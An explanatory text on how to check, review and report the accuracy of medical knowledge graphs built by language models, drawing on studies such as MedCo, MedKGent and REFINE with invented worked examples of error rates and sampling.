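*Synthetic Hospital* discarded the model's SNOMED CT codes and searched the vocabulary by name instead. This found a code for 88.0% of diagnoses and ruled out invented codes. However, the last search step accepts the nearest concept above a similarity threshold, which can be the wrong one.

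### Associations in patient records

Patient records can show that a drug and a diagnosis tend to occur together even when the drug has no effect on the disease. MedCo's statistical filter also tests for this co-occurrence.

In an invented set of 10,000 patients, 2,000 have depression. Of those 2,000, 20% take amitriptyline and 15% have diabetic neuropathy. Among the other 8,000, the figures are 4% and 5%. Within each group, the drug and the neuropathy are unrelated, so 60 patients with depression and 16 without it have both. If the two were also unrelated across all 10,000 patients, only about 50 would have both, but 76 do. The chi-square statistic is about 15, so the pair would easily pass a significance test even if amitriptyline did nothing for nerve pain.

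Rotmensch and colleagues found such errors in real emergency records. Two of their three statistical models listed bone loss as a symptom of shingles and of hiatal hernia, probably because all three are common in old age. Their best model, noisy OR, partly avoided the problem by estimating the effects of all diseases on a symptom together. Comparing patients with and without depression would also partly avoid the problem in the amitriptyline example, but only if the builder thinks of depression and the records include it.

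Records can also miss well-known relations. A bull's-eye rash is a classic sign of Lyme disease, but staff spelled it in so many ways that the software recognized it fewer than ten times in 273,174 visits and dropped it.

### Labels, guidelines and papers

A drug label shows which uses a regulator has approved, so it is often the quickest source to check for `treats`. It is also a good source for `contraindicated_for`, because labels have a section for contraindications. But doctors prescribe many drugs for uses that the label doesn't mention, so a check against US labels alone would leave the amitriptyline edge without support.

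Guidelines cover many of those unapproved uses and usually specify which patients they apply to. But they go out of date, and their recommendations don't always rest on strong trials. To judge how strong the evidence is, a reviewer has to read the trials or a systematic review of them.

Papers that mention both terms of a relation are much easier to find than papers that support it. A search for amitriptyline and diabetic neuropathy would return trials in which the drug worked, trials in which it didn't, and papers that mention both terms for some other reason. *Adaptive Knowledge Graphs Enhance Medical Question Answering* (Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves a description of each medical term from sources such as PubMed, an index of medical research. GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that Handler also used, then infers the relation from the two descriptions.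 For the amitriptyline edge, one description could cover the drug and the other the disease, without either mentioning the drug as a treatment for the disease. A PubMed reference attached to that edge would appear to support a claim that the source doesn't make.

Automatic database checks can be too loose in a similar way. Xie and colleagues looked up some of their edges between genes in KEGG, a database of biological pathways, and counted an edge as supported if both genes belonged to the same pathway. They point out that an edge can pass this check even when its claimed direction is wrong. They also looked up links between drugs and cancers in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of studies, but a registered trial shows that researchers planned to test a drug, not that it worked.

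### When a database doesn't contain the edge

The 2017 study by Rotmensch and colleagues shows how misleading a missing entry can be. They compared their links between diseases and symptoms with Google's health knowledge graph, which supplies the health information beside Google's search results. Google built the graph using data mining and extensive checking by experts. They also asked physicians to rate the links.

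When noisy OR had recovered half of the edges it should have found, its precision, the share of proposed edges that were correct, was 23% judged against Google's graph and 87% judged by physicians. Each standard has its own list of edges to recover, so the two figures don't describe exactly the same set of edges. But that can't explain much of the gap, since precision by the physicians' standard was still 85% when the model had recovered 60% of the edges.

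The two diseases for which they published full comparisons show the same pattern:

| Disease | Symptoms proposed by noisy OR | Also in Google's graph | Accepted by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstones | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| Middle ear infection | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Some of the missing symptoms differ from those in Google's graph only in wording or severity. For gallstones, the graph lists "abdominal discomfort" where the model proposed "abdominal pain". Others, such as fever and tenderness, are absent. Google built its graph for the public and did not intend it to be exhaustive, so Rotmensch and colleagues used it only to rank their models, not to measure their accuracy.

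The physicians also rejected some edges in Google's graph, rating three of its 13 gallstone symptoms as never happening: night pain, flatulence and pain between the shoulder blades. The last rejection is questionable, because patient guides commonly list that symptom. Neither the graph nor the physicians' ratings should be treated as definitive.

Official vocabularies have gaps too. *Synthetic Hospital* tested its graph of linked diagnoses against 119 relationships that a physician had listed before the links were built. The graph contained 111 of them (93%), but physicians had added 15 of those by hand, such as the link between atrial fibrillation and stroke. The other 96 came from links derived from SNOMED CT, shared body sites and shared findings. A check based on those links alone would have failed to confirm 23 genuine relationships (19%), including the one between severe vomiting in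 pregnancy and Wernicke encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1.

A low match with a database can even be a product of the arithmetic. Yao, Sannabhadti and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?*, asked four models, all now outdated, for drugs that treat 30 diagnoses. They compared the answers with 105,290 drug–diagnosis pairs assembled from UMLS, DrugCentral and two other sources. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

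Dice = 2 × (drugs on both lists) / (drugs on list 1 + drugs on list 2)

With the most detailed prompt, the Dice coefficient was as high as 0.85 between two models but below 0.03 between any model and the reference. Yao and colleagues suggest that detailed prompts may reinforce biases that the models share, which is possible, but the low scores against the reference don't show that the models' answers were wrong. The models recovered at most 1.5% of the reference drugs because they gave short lists and the reference lists were long. Even if a model named five drugs, all correct, for a disease with 335 reference drugs, its Dice coefficient would be only 2 × 5 / 340, or about 0.03.

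The length of the reference lists is a reason for caution. None of the four sources had more than 14,850 treatment pairs before the researchers converted them to ICD and ATC codes, but the total afterwards was 105,290. This suggests that the conversion matched many single claims to several codes each, some of which may not fit the original claim.

The more complete a database is, the more likely it is that an edge missing from it is false. Suppose that 5% of a graph's edges are false and that a database contains 2% of the false ones by mistake. If it contains 60% of the true edges, an edge missing from it has an 11% chance of being false. If it contains 95% of the true edges, the chance is 51%. Builders should therefore record "not found" with the database's name and version, and treat it as a warning only where the database is nearly complete for that relation type.

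### Two tests of model judges

A model judge can rate thousands of edges in the time a clinician needs to rate a few, so using it for most of the review is appealing. Two studies compared such judges with experts, with quite different results.

In *MedKGent*, two experts trained in medicine and computer science rated 2,767 edges extracted from 1,000 research abstracts as correct, likely correct, likely incorrect or incorrect. The researchers counted the first two ratings as valid, and both experts found more than 86% of the edges valid. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced, rated the same edges under the same instructions. The experts agreed with about 95% of each model's valid ratings (precision), and each model approved about 95% of the edges that the experts had found valid (recall).

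These figures are less impressive than they look, because a judge that approved every edge would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of about 87%. They also don't directly show how many errors the judges caught, but they allow a rough estimate. If 87% of the edges were valid, about 2,407 were valid and 360 were invalid. A judge with 95% recall and 95% precision would have approved about 2,287 valid edges and 120 invalid ones, so it would have missed about a third of the errors. These counts give a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, which fits the paper's report that most kappas between raters were above 0.6.

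Xie and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge the 51 edges that their two experts had rated. Its verdict matched the experts' settled verdict on 33 (65%). In all 18 disagreements, the experts had accepted the edge and the model rejected it.

| | *MedKGent* | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edges judged | 2,767 | 51 |
| Correct edges that the judge accepted | about 95% | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| False edges that the judge accepted | about a third (calculated) | 0 of 3 |

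Xie and colleagues call their judge conservative but warn that its tendency to accept errors is "essentially untestable" with only three wrong edges. By the formula for a sample without failures, a judge that rejects all three could still accept up to 63% of wrong edges overall. The study does show that the judge would be a poor way to estimate an error rate, since it rejected 41% of the edges while the experts found 6% wrong.

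DeepSeek-V3 was a lenient judge in one study and a severe one in the other. Its instructions may explain much of the difference. *MedKGent*'s "likely correct" category includes relations that can reasonably be inferred from the abstract, even if the label is imprecise. Xie and colleagues required the cited sentence to support the edge. A builder who changes the instructions or the text the judge reads should therefore test the judge again.

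Both studies also used extracted edges. A judge checking an inferred edge can rely only on its training, as did the model that proposed the edge, so these results don't apply to a graph like MedCo's.

Readers should also check whether the experts in a review were people. Rezaei and colleagues cite high "expert" scores, such as 9 out of 10, as evidence that their graph is reliable, but these experts were language models such as GPT-4. OpenAI made both GPT-4 and the model that inferred the relations.

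### What agreement between models is worth

A builder can have several models build the graph and keep the edges they agree on, instead of using one model as a judge. Xie and colleagues tested this idea by giving their four models the same abstracts and prompt. They compared each pair of graphs using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in at least one. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.11, so even the most similar pair shared only about one in nine of their combined edges.

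The models produced 95,981 different edges. Only 1,086 (1.1%) appeared in all four graphs, and 85% appeared in just one. Yet the experts accepted more than 90% of the edges they sampled, so most of the disagreement can't have come from errors. The models mainly chose different statements from the same abstracts. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in labels, since two edges counted as the same only if both concepts and the relation matched. Deleting every edge that only one model proposed would have removed most of the graph, including many correct edges.

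Agreement did little to raise support in outside databases:

| Edges | Share with database support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek-V3) | 37.7% | 35.8% to 39.7% |
| Proposed by at least two models | 35.8% | |
| Proposed by at least three models | 36.9% | |
| Proposed by all four models | 42.3% | 36.2% to 48.6% |

Only the unanimous edges did better than the best single model, and the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The databases covered only certain links between genes, which included none of the 51 edges in the experts' first sample. The support rates therefore can't show how often unanimous edges were correct.

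Models can share errors because developers train them on much of the same public text, including outdated advice, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Models may also interpret an ambiguous prompt the same way, for instance by taking "fluid and electrolyte disorders" to mean low potassium.

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of agreement between models. Suppose that 5% of the proposed edges are false, and that each of four models accepts 95% of true edges and a third of false ones, roughly as in *MedKGent*. If their errors are independent, only 0.08% of the edges that all four accept are false. If all four make exactly the same decisions, the figure is 1.8%, more than 20 times as high, and the last three models add no information. Real models will be somewhere in between, and the builder can't use the amount of agreement alone to determine where.

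Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *MedKGent* ran its extraction prompt 50 times for each abstract and kept an edge if it appeared in at least 60% of the runs. When a later paper yielded the same edge, the software combined the old confidence s and the new confidence s′:

combined confidence = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − s′)

Confidences of 0.7 and 0.9 from two papers combine to 0.97 in the graph. This would be reasonable if the confidences were true probabilities and each paper provided an independent test. But if the model consistently misreads a common phrase, each new paper containing that phrase raises the graph's confidence score for the same mistake.

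Some knowledge graph builders combine agreement and evidence into a single score. In *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026) extract edges from cancer patients' reports and calculate a weighted average of three numbers. The first measures how well the evidence matches the edge, the second measures how consistently the edge reappears under different prompts, and the third is GPT-4o's rating of the edge's plausibility. With equal weights, an edge with scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9 would score 0.7 despite having hardly any evidence behind it.

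*Clinical Graph-JEPA* gives each medication–diagnosis edge separate values for the model's confidence, treatment evidence in drug databases, and the closeness of the two concepts in a clinical vocabulary. The paper treats high-scoring edges as plausible candidates, not verified facts. Separate values are more useful for a review than a combined score, because a builder can find the edges that models are confident in but no source supports.

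### Choosing the edges that clinicians see

Clinicians' time is limited, so the automatic checks are most useful for deciding where to spend it. One workable procedure is as follows:

1. Look up every code and compare its official name with the term in the edge. Send mismatches to a clinical coder, since they aren't medical questions.
2. Check each edge against named labels, guidelines and databases, and record "supports", "contradicts" or "not found". A label that lists a disease as a contraindication for a drug contradicts an edge claiming that the drug treats it.
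3. Give each pair of codes to two judges from different developers, neither of them the developer of the model that built the graph. Ask them to choose a relation without seeing the original label or rationale.
4. Send clinicians every edge that could cause serious harm, every edge that a source contradicts, and every edge for which a judge chose a medically different relation. Include "not found" edges only if the source is nearly complete for that relation type.
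5. Draw a random sample of the edges that passed and mix them with the flagged ones. Hide the results of the checks until the clinicians have submitted their first ratings.

Xie and colleagues took a similar precaution, leaving the judge's verdict off the experts' rating sheets so that it wouldn't influence them.

The random sample is necessary because the flagged edges can't show what the checks missed. Suppose the checks flag 600 edges in a graph of 10,000. Clinicians review all 600, along with 300 of the 9,400 that passed:

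| Group | Edges in graph | Reviewed | False in review | Estimated false in graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Passed | 9,400 | 300 | 3 | 94 |
| All | 10,000 | 900 | 153 | 244 |

The estimated error rate for the whole graph is 2.4%. After the builder corrects the 150 false edges among the flagged ones, roughly 90 false edges probably remain in the passed group. The Wilson interval for 3 in 300 is 0.3% to 2.9%, so that group could have contained about 30 to 270 false edges.

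By the same numbers, the checks caught about 150 of 244 false edges, or 61%, with an interval of 35% to 82%. If planted edges show that the clinicians miss some errors, the builder has to correct both groups' error rates before calculating this share.

At two minutes an edge, the 900 ratings would take each clinician 30 hours. The three false edges that passed are worth examining because they may have a common cause, such as a code group that every model misinterprets. If they do, the builder can search the 9,100 passed edges that nobody has reviewed for other errors with that cause.

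## Reporting the result and limiting its reuse

Most people who use a reviewed graph will know about the review only from a sentence or two in a paper. If the paper says only that clinicians "validated" the graph, users can't tell how many edges the clinicians saw or whether their own copy contains the same edges. The builder can prevent much of this confusion by publishing the details of the review and stating which graph and which use the result applies to.

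### What to report

Three published guidelines cover most of what a report needs. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, have 15 items for studies in which people rate the same things. In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (2013), Oster, Carney and colleagues applied GRRAS to a set of biopsies for testing pathologists. They suggested adding two items, a description of the population the cases came from and the method for deciding the correct diagnosis. They had deliberately included extra cases of two less common, difficult diagnoses and planned to adjust for this in the analysis. A builder who reviews extra contraindications has to make the same kind of adjustment.

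The other two guidelines concern language models in medicine. The checklist in Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, includes the model's version, the assessors' qualifications and instructions, and the intended use. The MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist in Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, covers the model in more detail. It includes the date of access, the full text of representative prompts, the settings that control randomness and the number of times the researchers ran each prompt.

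| Part of the report | What to state | Guideline with a relevant item |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Version, date and number of edges of each relation type | None |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, date of use, full prompt and settings | TRIPOD-LLM, MI-CLEAR-LLM |
| Sampled population | Which edges could have entered the sample, and which relation types the builder left out | GRRAS |
| Selection rule | Random or not, and the number of edges from each stratum | GRRAS |
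| Reviewers | Number, specialties, experience and any connection to the builder | GRRAS, TRIPOD-LLM |
| Information shown | Whether reviewers saw definitions, rationales, statistics or confidence scores | GRRAS |
| Rating guide | Full text, with examples | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Ratings | Every reviewer's rating of every edge, including "cannot judge" | GRRAS |
| Disputes | How reviewers settled them, and the ratings before discussion | Oster and colleagues' additions to GRRAS |
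| Planted false edges | How many of each kind reviewers caught | None |
| Error rate | Weighted by stratum, with an interval | TRIPOD-LLM, in general terms |
| False edges | Every edge rated wrong, and what the builder did about it | None |

The list of false edges is probably the most useful part for anyone who reuses the graph, because they can delete those edges from their own copy and search for other errors with the same cause.

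GRRAS also treats reliability and agreement as separate results. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement as how far ratings are identical, and reliability as how well a measurement distinguishes between the things measured. MedCo's ratings are some evidence of agreement but hardly any of reliability, because nearly all of them were high. Pittelkow and colleagues are preparing a revision of GRRAS called GRRAS-COSMIN, so builders should check whether it has appeared.

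Incomplete reports are common. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, examined 71 studies in which people rated language models' answers to health questions. They found that most panels had five or fewer members and many studies used five-point scales, and they concluded that the methods were not standardized enough. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that many left out details of the model and the prompts. MedCo's paper is fairly typical, with two reviewers, a five-point scale and an unnamed model.

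### Two summaries of the same review

Suppose clinicians review the invented graph of 10,000 edges by checking all 100 contraindications and a simple random sample of 299 other edges. They find 30 false contraindications and three other false edges. A weak summary would be:

> Expert clinicians validated the knowledge graph and found that 92% of its relations were correct.

The 92% is the share of reviewed edges that were correct (366 of 399). Because a quarter of the reviewed edges were contraindications, this figure makes the graph as a whole look worse than it is and the contraindications look much better. A defensible summary takes more space:

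> Two physicians and a pharmacist reviewed 399 of the 10,000 edges in version 1.0: all 100 contraindications and a simple random sample of 299 others. They did not see the model's rationales. They rated 30 contraindications and three other edges false, which gives a weighted error rate of 1.3% (95% interval 0.6% to 3.2%). They caught 40 of 50 planted false edges, so the true rate is probably nearer 1.6%. Version 1.1 omits the 33 false edges. The reviewers did not look for missing edges.

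The interval reflects only the sample of 299, because the reviewers checked every contraindication. The 1.6% is the weighted rate divided by the reviewers' sensitivity of 80%, and it assumes they raised no false alarms.

The builder can also store the review status with each edge, for example "rated correct in version 1.0, November 2026" or "not reviewed", so that anyone who copies part of the graph copies the status too. In the invented graph, 9,601 edges would be labelled "not reviewed", which would make it harder to describe the whole graph as validated.

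### How REFINE reused MedCo's review

REFINE, the later prediction system from the same group, shows how a review's result can be applied to more than was reviewed. In the September 2026 paper, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues write that they reuse MedCo's construction method, "where the induced relation schema and representative KG edges were clinically validated". In the next sentence they call the result "this validated global TKG" (text-attributed knowledge graph), although the reviewers rated only fifty edges.

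The researchers had a sound reason for reusing the method. REFINE addresses how much of the graph to attach to each code in a patient's history. If they had also changed how they built the graph, they couldn't have told which change improved the predictions. In the ethics section, they write that nobody should use the system for clinical decisions without prospective validation, a fairness evaluation and expert oversight.

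REFINE's graph may not be the one the clinicians sampled. The researchers divided the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested the system on each in turn after training it on the others. They calculated the patient statistics from the training data only. This is good practice because it keeps test patients' records from shaping the graph used to predict their own diagnoses, but it means that each fold can produce a slightly different graph. For example, if a pair of codes had to appear together in at least ten visits to pass the filter (an invented cut-off) and did so in 12 visits in the full data, it would average only about 9.6 in four fifths of the data and would often drop out. The statistics in the prompt would also change, and the model might assign a different label to a borderline pair.

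The MIMIC-III records also differ between the two papers. Both sets cover 7,515 patients and 12,430 samples, but the average sample has about 70 drug codes in the MedCo paper and 55 in the REFINE paper. The researchers must have prepared the records differently, which would affect the counts for many pairs. The summary figures for MIMIC-IV are identical in both papers.

Most common edges, such as metformin treating type 2 diabetes, probably appear in every version. How much of the earlier review still applies depends on the part:

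| Part of the earlier review | Does it transfer to a rebuilt graph? |
|---|---|
| Rating guide, sampling plan and planted edges | Yes, after a check that the definitions and references are current |
| Rating of one particular edge | Yes, if the codes, label, direction and meaning are the same and the medical evidence hasn't changed |
| Approval of a relation type's definition | Yes, but it doesn't show that the model applies the label correctly |
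| Error rate or mean rating | Only for the part of the graph that hasn't changed |
| Result for relation types outside the sample | There is nothing to transfer |

REFINE also relies on text that clinicians may not have reviewed. Its prediction software receives the model's rationale for each edge and a model-written description of each code. The MedCo paper reports ratings of whether the edges were correct, but no clinician ratings of the rationales or descriptions.

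A builder can sometimes reuse part of an earlier review after rebuilding a graph. If the original sample was random, the sampled edges that survive the rebuild are still a random sample of all the surviving edges. Suppose that 9,000 of the rebuilt graph's 10,000 edges match the old version exactly, and that 270 of these were in the old sample, three of them false. Reviewers then draw 100 of the 1,000 new edges and find four false. The estimated error rate is 0.9 × 3/270 + 0.1 × 4/100, or 1.4%. After a change of model, so many edges may differ that it is simpler to sample the whole graph again.

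MedCo's researchers could look up their 50 reviewed edges in each of REFINE's graphs, although the result would describe only those 50. Until they do, the REFINE paper could accurately say, "Two clinicians rated 50 edges from an earlier graph built by the same method and called none of them wrong; this study includes no review of the rebuilt graphs."

### Looking for missing edges

Reviewers who rate a graph's edges judge only the relations it contains. A graph whose only edge is metformin → `treats` → type 2 diabetes would get a perfect score despite omitting almost all medical knowledge.

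In MedCo, a real relation can be lost when the filter discards a rare or weakly associated pair, when the model abstains, or when the final clean-up removes a low-confidence answer. Reviewers may notice a missed relation among the `no_significant_relation` edges, but they never see the pairs that the filter removed. Asking them to check a random sample of absent pairs would waste their time, because most pairs of codes have no relation worth recording.

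A better test starts from the codes:

1. The builder draws codes at random, with separate strata for diagnoses, drugs and procedures and for common and rare codes.
2. Two clinicians who know the subject receive the codes, their official names and the relation definitions. Without seeing the graph, each lists the relations that a good graph should contain.
3. A third clinician checks the combined list against named references, and a clinical coder matches each term to the graph's codes.
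4. The builder looks up every listed relation and records whether it is present, present with another label or direction, or absent, and at which step it disappeared.

The physician's list of relationships in *Synthetic Hospital* served a similar purpose. Two independent lists are more useful than one because their overlap can be used to estimate how many relations both clinicians forgot. Suppose one clinician lists 180 relations for 30 codes, the other lists 200, and 150 appear on both lists. Together they have named 230. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 180 × 200 / 150 = 240, so about ten relations are on neither list. The number missing is probably higher, because clinicians tend to remember the same well-known relations.

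Suppose the graph contains 161 of the 230 with the correct label and direction, a recall of 70%:

| Result | Contraindications | Other relations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and correct | 6 | 155 | 161 |
| Present with another label or direction | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Removed by the filter | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Lost through abstention or clean-up | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Total expected | 40 | 190 | 230 |

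The graph contains only 15% of the contraindications but 82% of the other relations. Since the filter removed most of the missing contraindications, a better model or prompt would hardly help. The builder would have to exempt contraindications from the filter or add them from drug labels.

### Better predictions from false edges

There is good evidence that MedCo helps predict diagnoses at the next visit. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues report that the full system raised the AUPRC on MIMIC-IV from 45.10 to 50.00. Most of the gain comes from the graph alone, and most of the rest comes from the model-written descriptions and from further training of the small language model that processes them. In the later REFINE experiments, MedCo raised the score by a similar amount, from 43.56 to 48.28.

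These gains don't show that the edges are true. In the version of MedCo with a graph but no text, the software uses relation names only to group edges that it processes in the same way. If the researchers swapped the names `treats` and `causes_adverse_event` throughout the graph and trained the system again, its predictions would be the same apart from random variation in training, even though nearly all the edges with those names would now be false and some would be dangerous.

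In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, a study outside medicine, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained systems that use a knowledge graph to answer common-sense questions or recommend products. They then altered every edge in the graph, for example by swapping relation types between edges or replacing the concept at one end. Some of these alterations had little or no effect on performance.

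*KAT-GNN* (2025) compared edges from a medical vocabulary with random edges in a system that predicts patients' risk. In the diagnosis graph, the AUROC was 0.7649 with the vocabulary's edges and 0.7594 with random edges, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the gain to meaningful relations. The difference was statistically significant, so meaning probably did help, but the gain was only 0.0055.

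MedCo's researchers could run a similar comparison using the control described in *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), in which software repeatedly swaps the end points of pairs of edges. Every edge keeps its label and direction, and every concept keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, but the claims become random. If MedCo did much better with its real graph than with a shuffled one, that would show that it matters which codes the graph links. It wouldn't show that the labels are medically correct, because consistently wrong labels can be just as useful for prediction.

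### Matching the review to the use

A graph used only as input to a prediction model can contain some false edges without doing much harm, because the model combines many edges and the builder can test its predictions on patients who weren't in the training data. Missing edges may matter more than false ones. In tests on general-knowledge graphs, *Less is More* (2024) found that adding random false edges hardly affected the prediction of missing links. On one graph of word meanings, the score fell only from 0.567 to 0.564. Deleting true edges reduced performance greatly. For this use, reviewing a random sample of a few hundred edges is enough to find gross errors, and testing the predictions matters more.

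A doctor who sees the edges may act on a single one, such as an edge stating that a drug treats a condition. If that edge is false, the accuracy of the other 9,999 doesn't help. The builder should have clinicians check every treatment and contraindication edge that doctors will see, attach a dated source to each, and test for missing edges. Missing contraindications are particularly dangerous because a doctor may take an empty list to mean that the drug is safe. The builder should therefore include a notice on the screen that the list is incomplete.

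A graph can move from one use to the other without anyone deciding that it should. A hospital might start with MedCo's predictions and later display the edges behind each prediction as an explanation. Doctors would then be reading medical claims that the researchers had checked only as input to software. Raman and colleagues' results also cast doubt on such explanations, because a system that performs equally well with altered edges may not depend on what the displayed edges mean. The builder should therefore state the intended use with the review result and treat a new use as a reason for another review.

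### When to review again

The builder should also decide in advance which changes to the graph or its surroundings require new ratings:

| Change | Why it matters | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The model may choose different labels for the same pairs. | A new random sample, plus all dangerous edges |
| New prompt | A small change in wording can alter many answers. | The same as for a new model, unless most edges match the old version |
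| New code version | A code or code group may have different members. | All edges attached to the changed codes, after a coder has listed them |
| New patient population | Other drugs or kinds of a disease may dominate a code group. | Edges for broad groups, and any pairs that newly pass the filter |
| New guideline or drug label | A correct edge may become outdated. | All edges on that subject, including missing ones |

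A model can change while keeping the same name. Park and colleagues note that a chatbot advertised as "gpt-4o" could have been any of three versions, from May, August or November 2024. They also cite a radiology study in which a model gave substantially different answers when asked to "determine" a liver imaging category instead of "calculate" it.

A new patient population can make a broad edge incorrect even if the medical evidence stays the same. For example, the edge between selective beta blockers and heart failure could pass the rating guide's 5% rule in one hospital and fail it in another that often prescribes atenolol.

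A builder who stores the source and date of each rating can handle guideline changes more easily. When the European heart failure guideline changed in August 2026, for example, a builder with these records could have found every edge that relied on the older definition of reduced ejection fraction.

The builder can detect changes in the model by regularly running the same prompt on a fixed set of 200 code pairs. Because answers can vary by chance, the builder first runs the set twice on the same model version. If six labels differ between those two runs and 31 differ after an update, the builder should rebuild the graph and have clinicians review it before using the new version. If only six or seven differ after the update, the model probably behaves much as it did before and makes the same mistakes.
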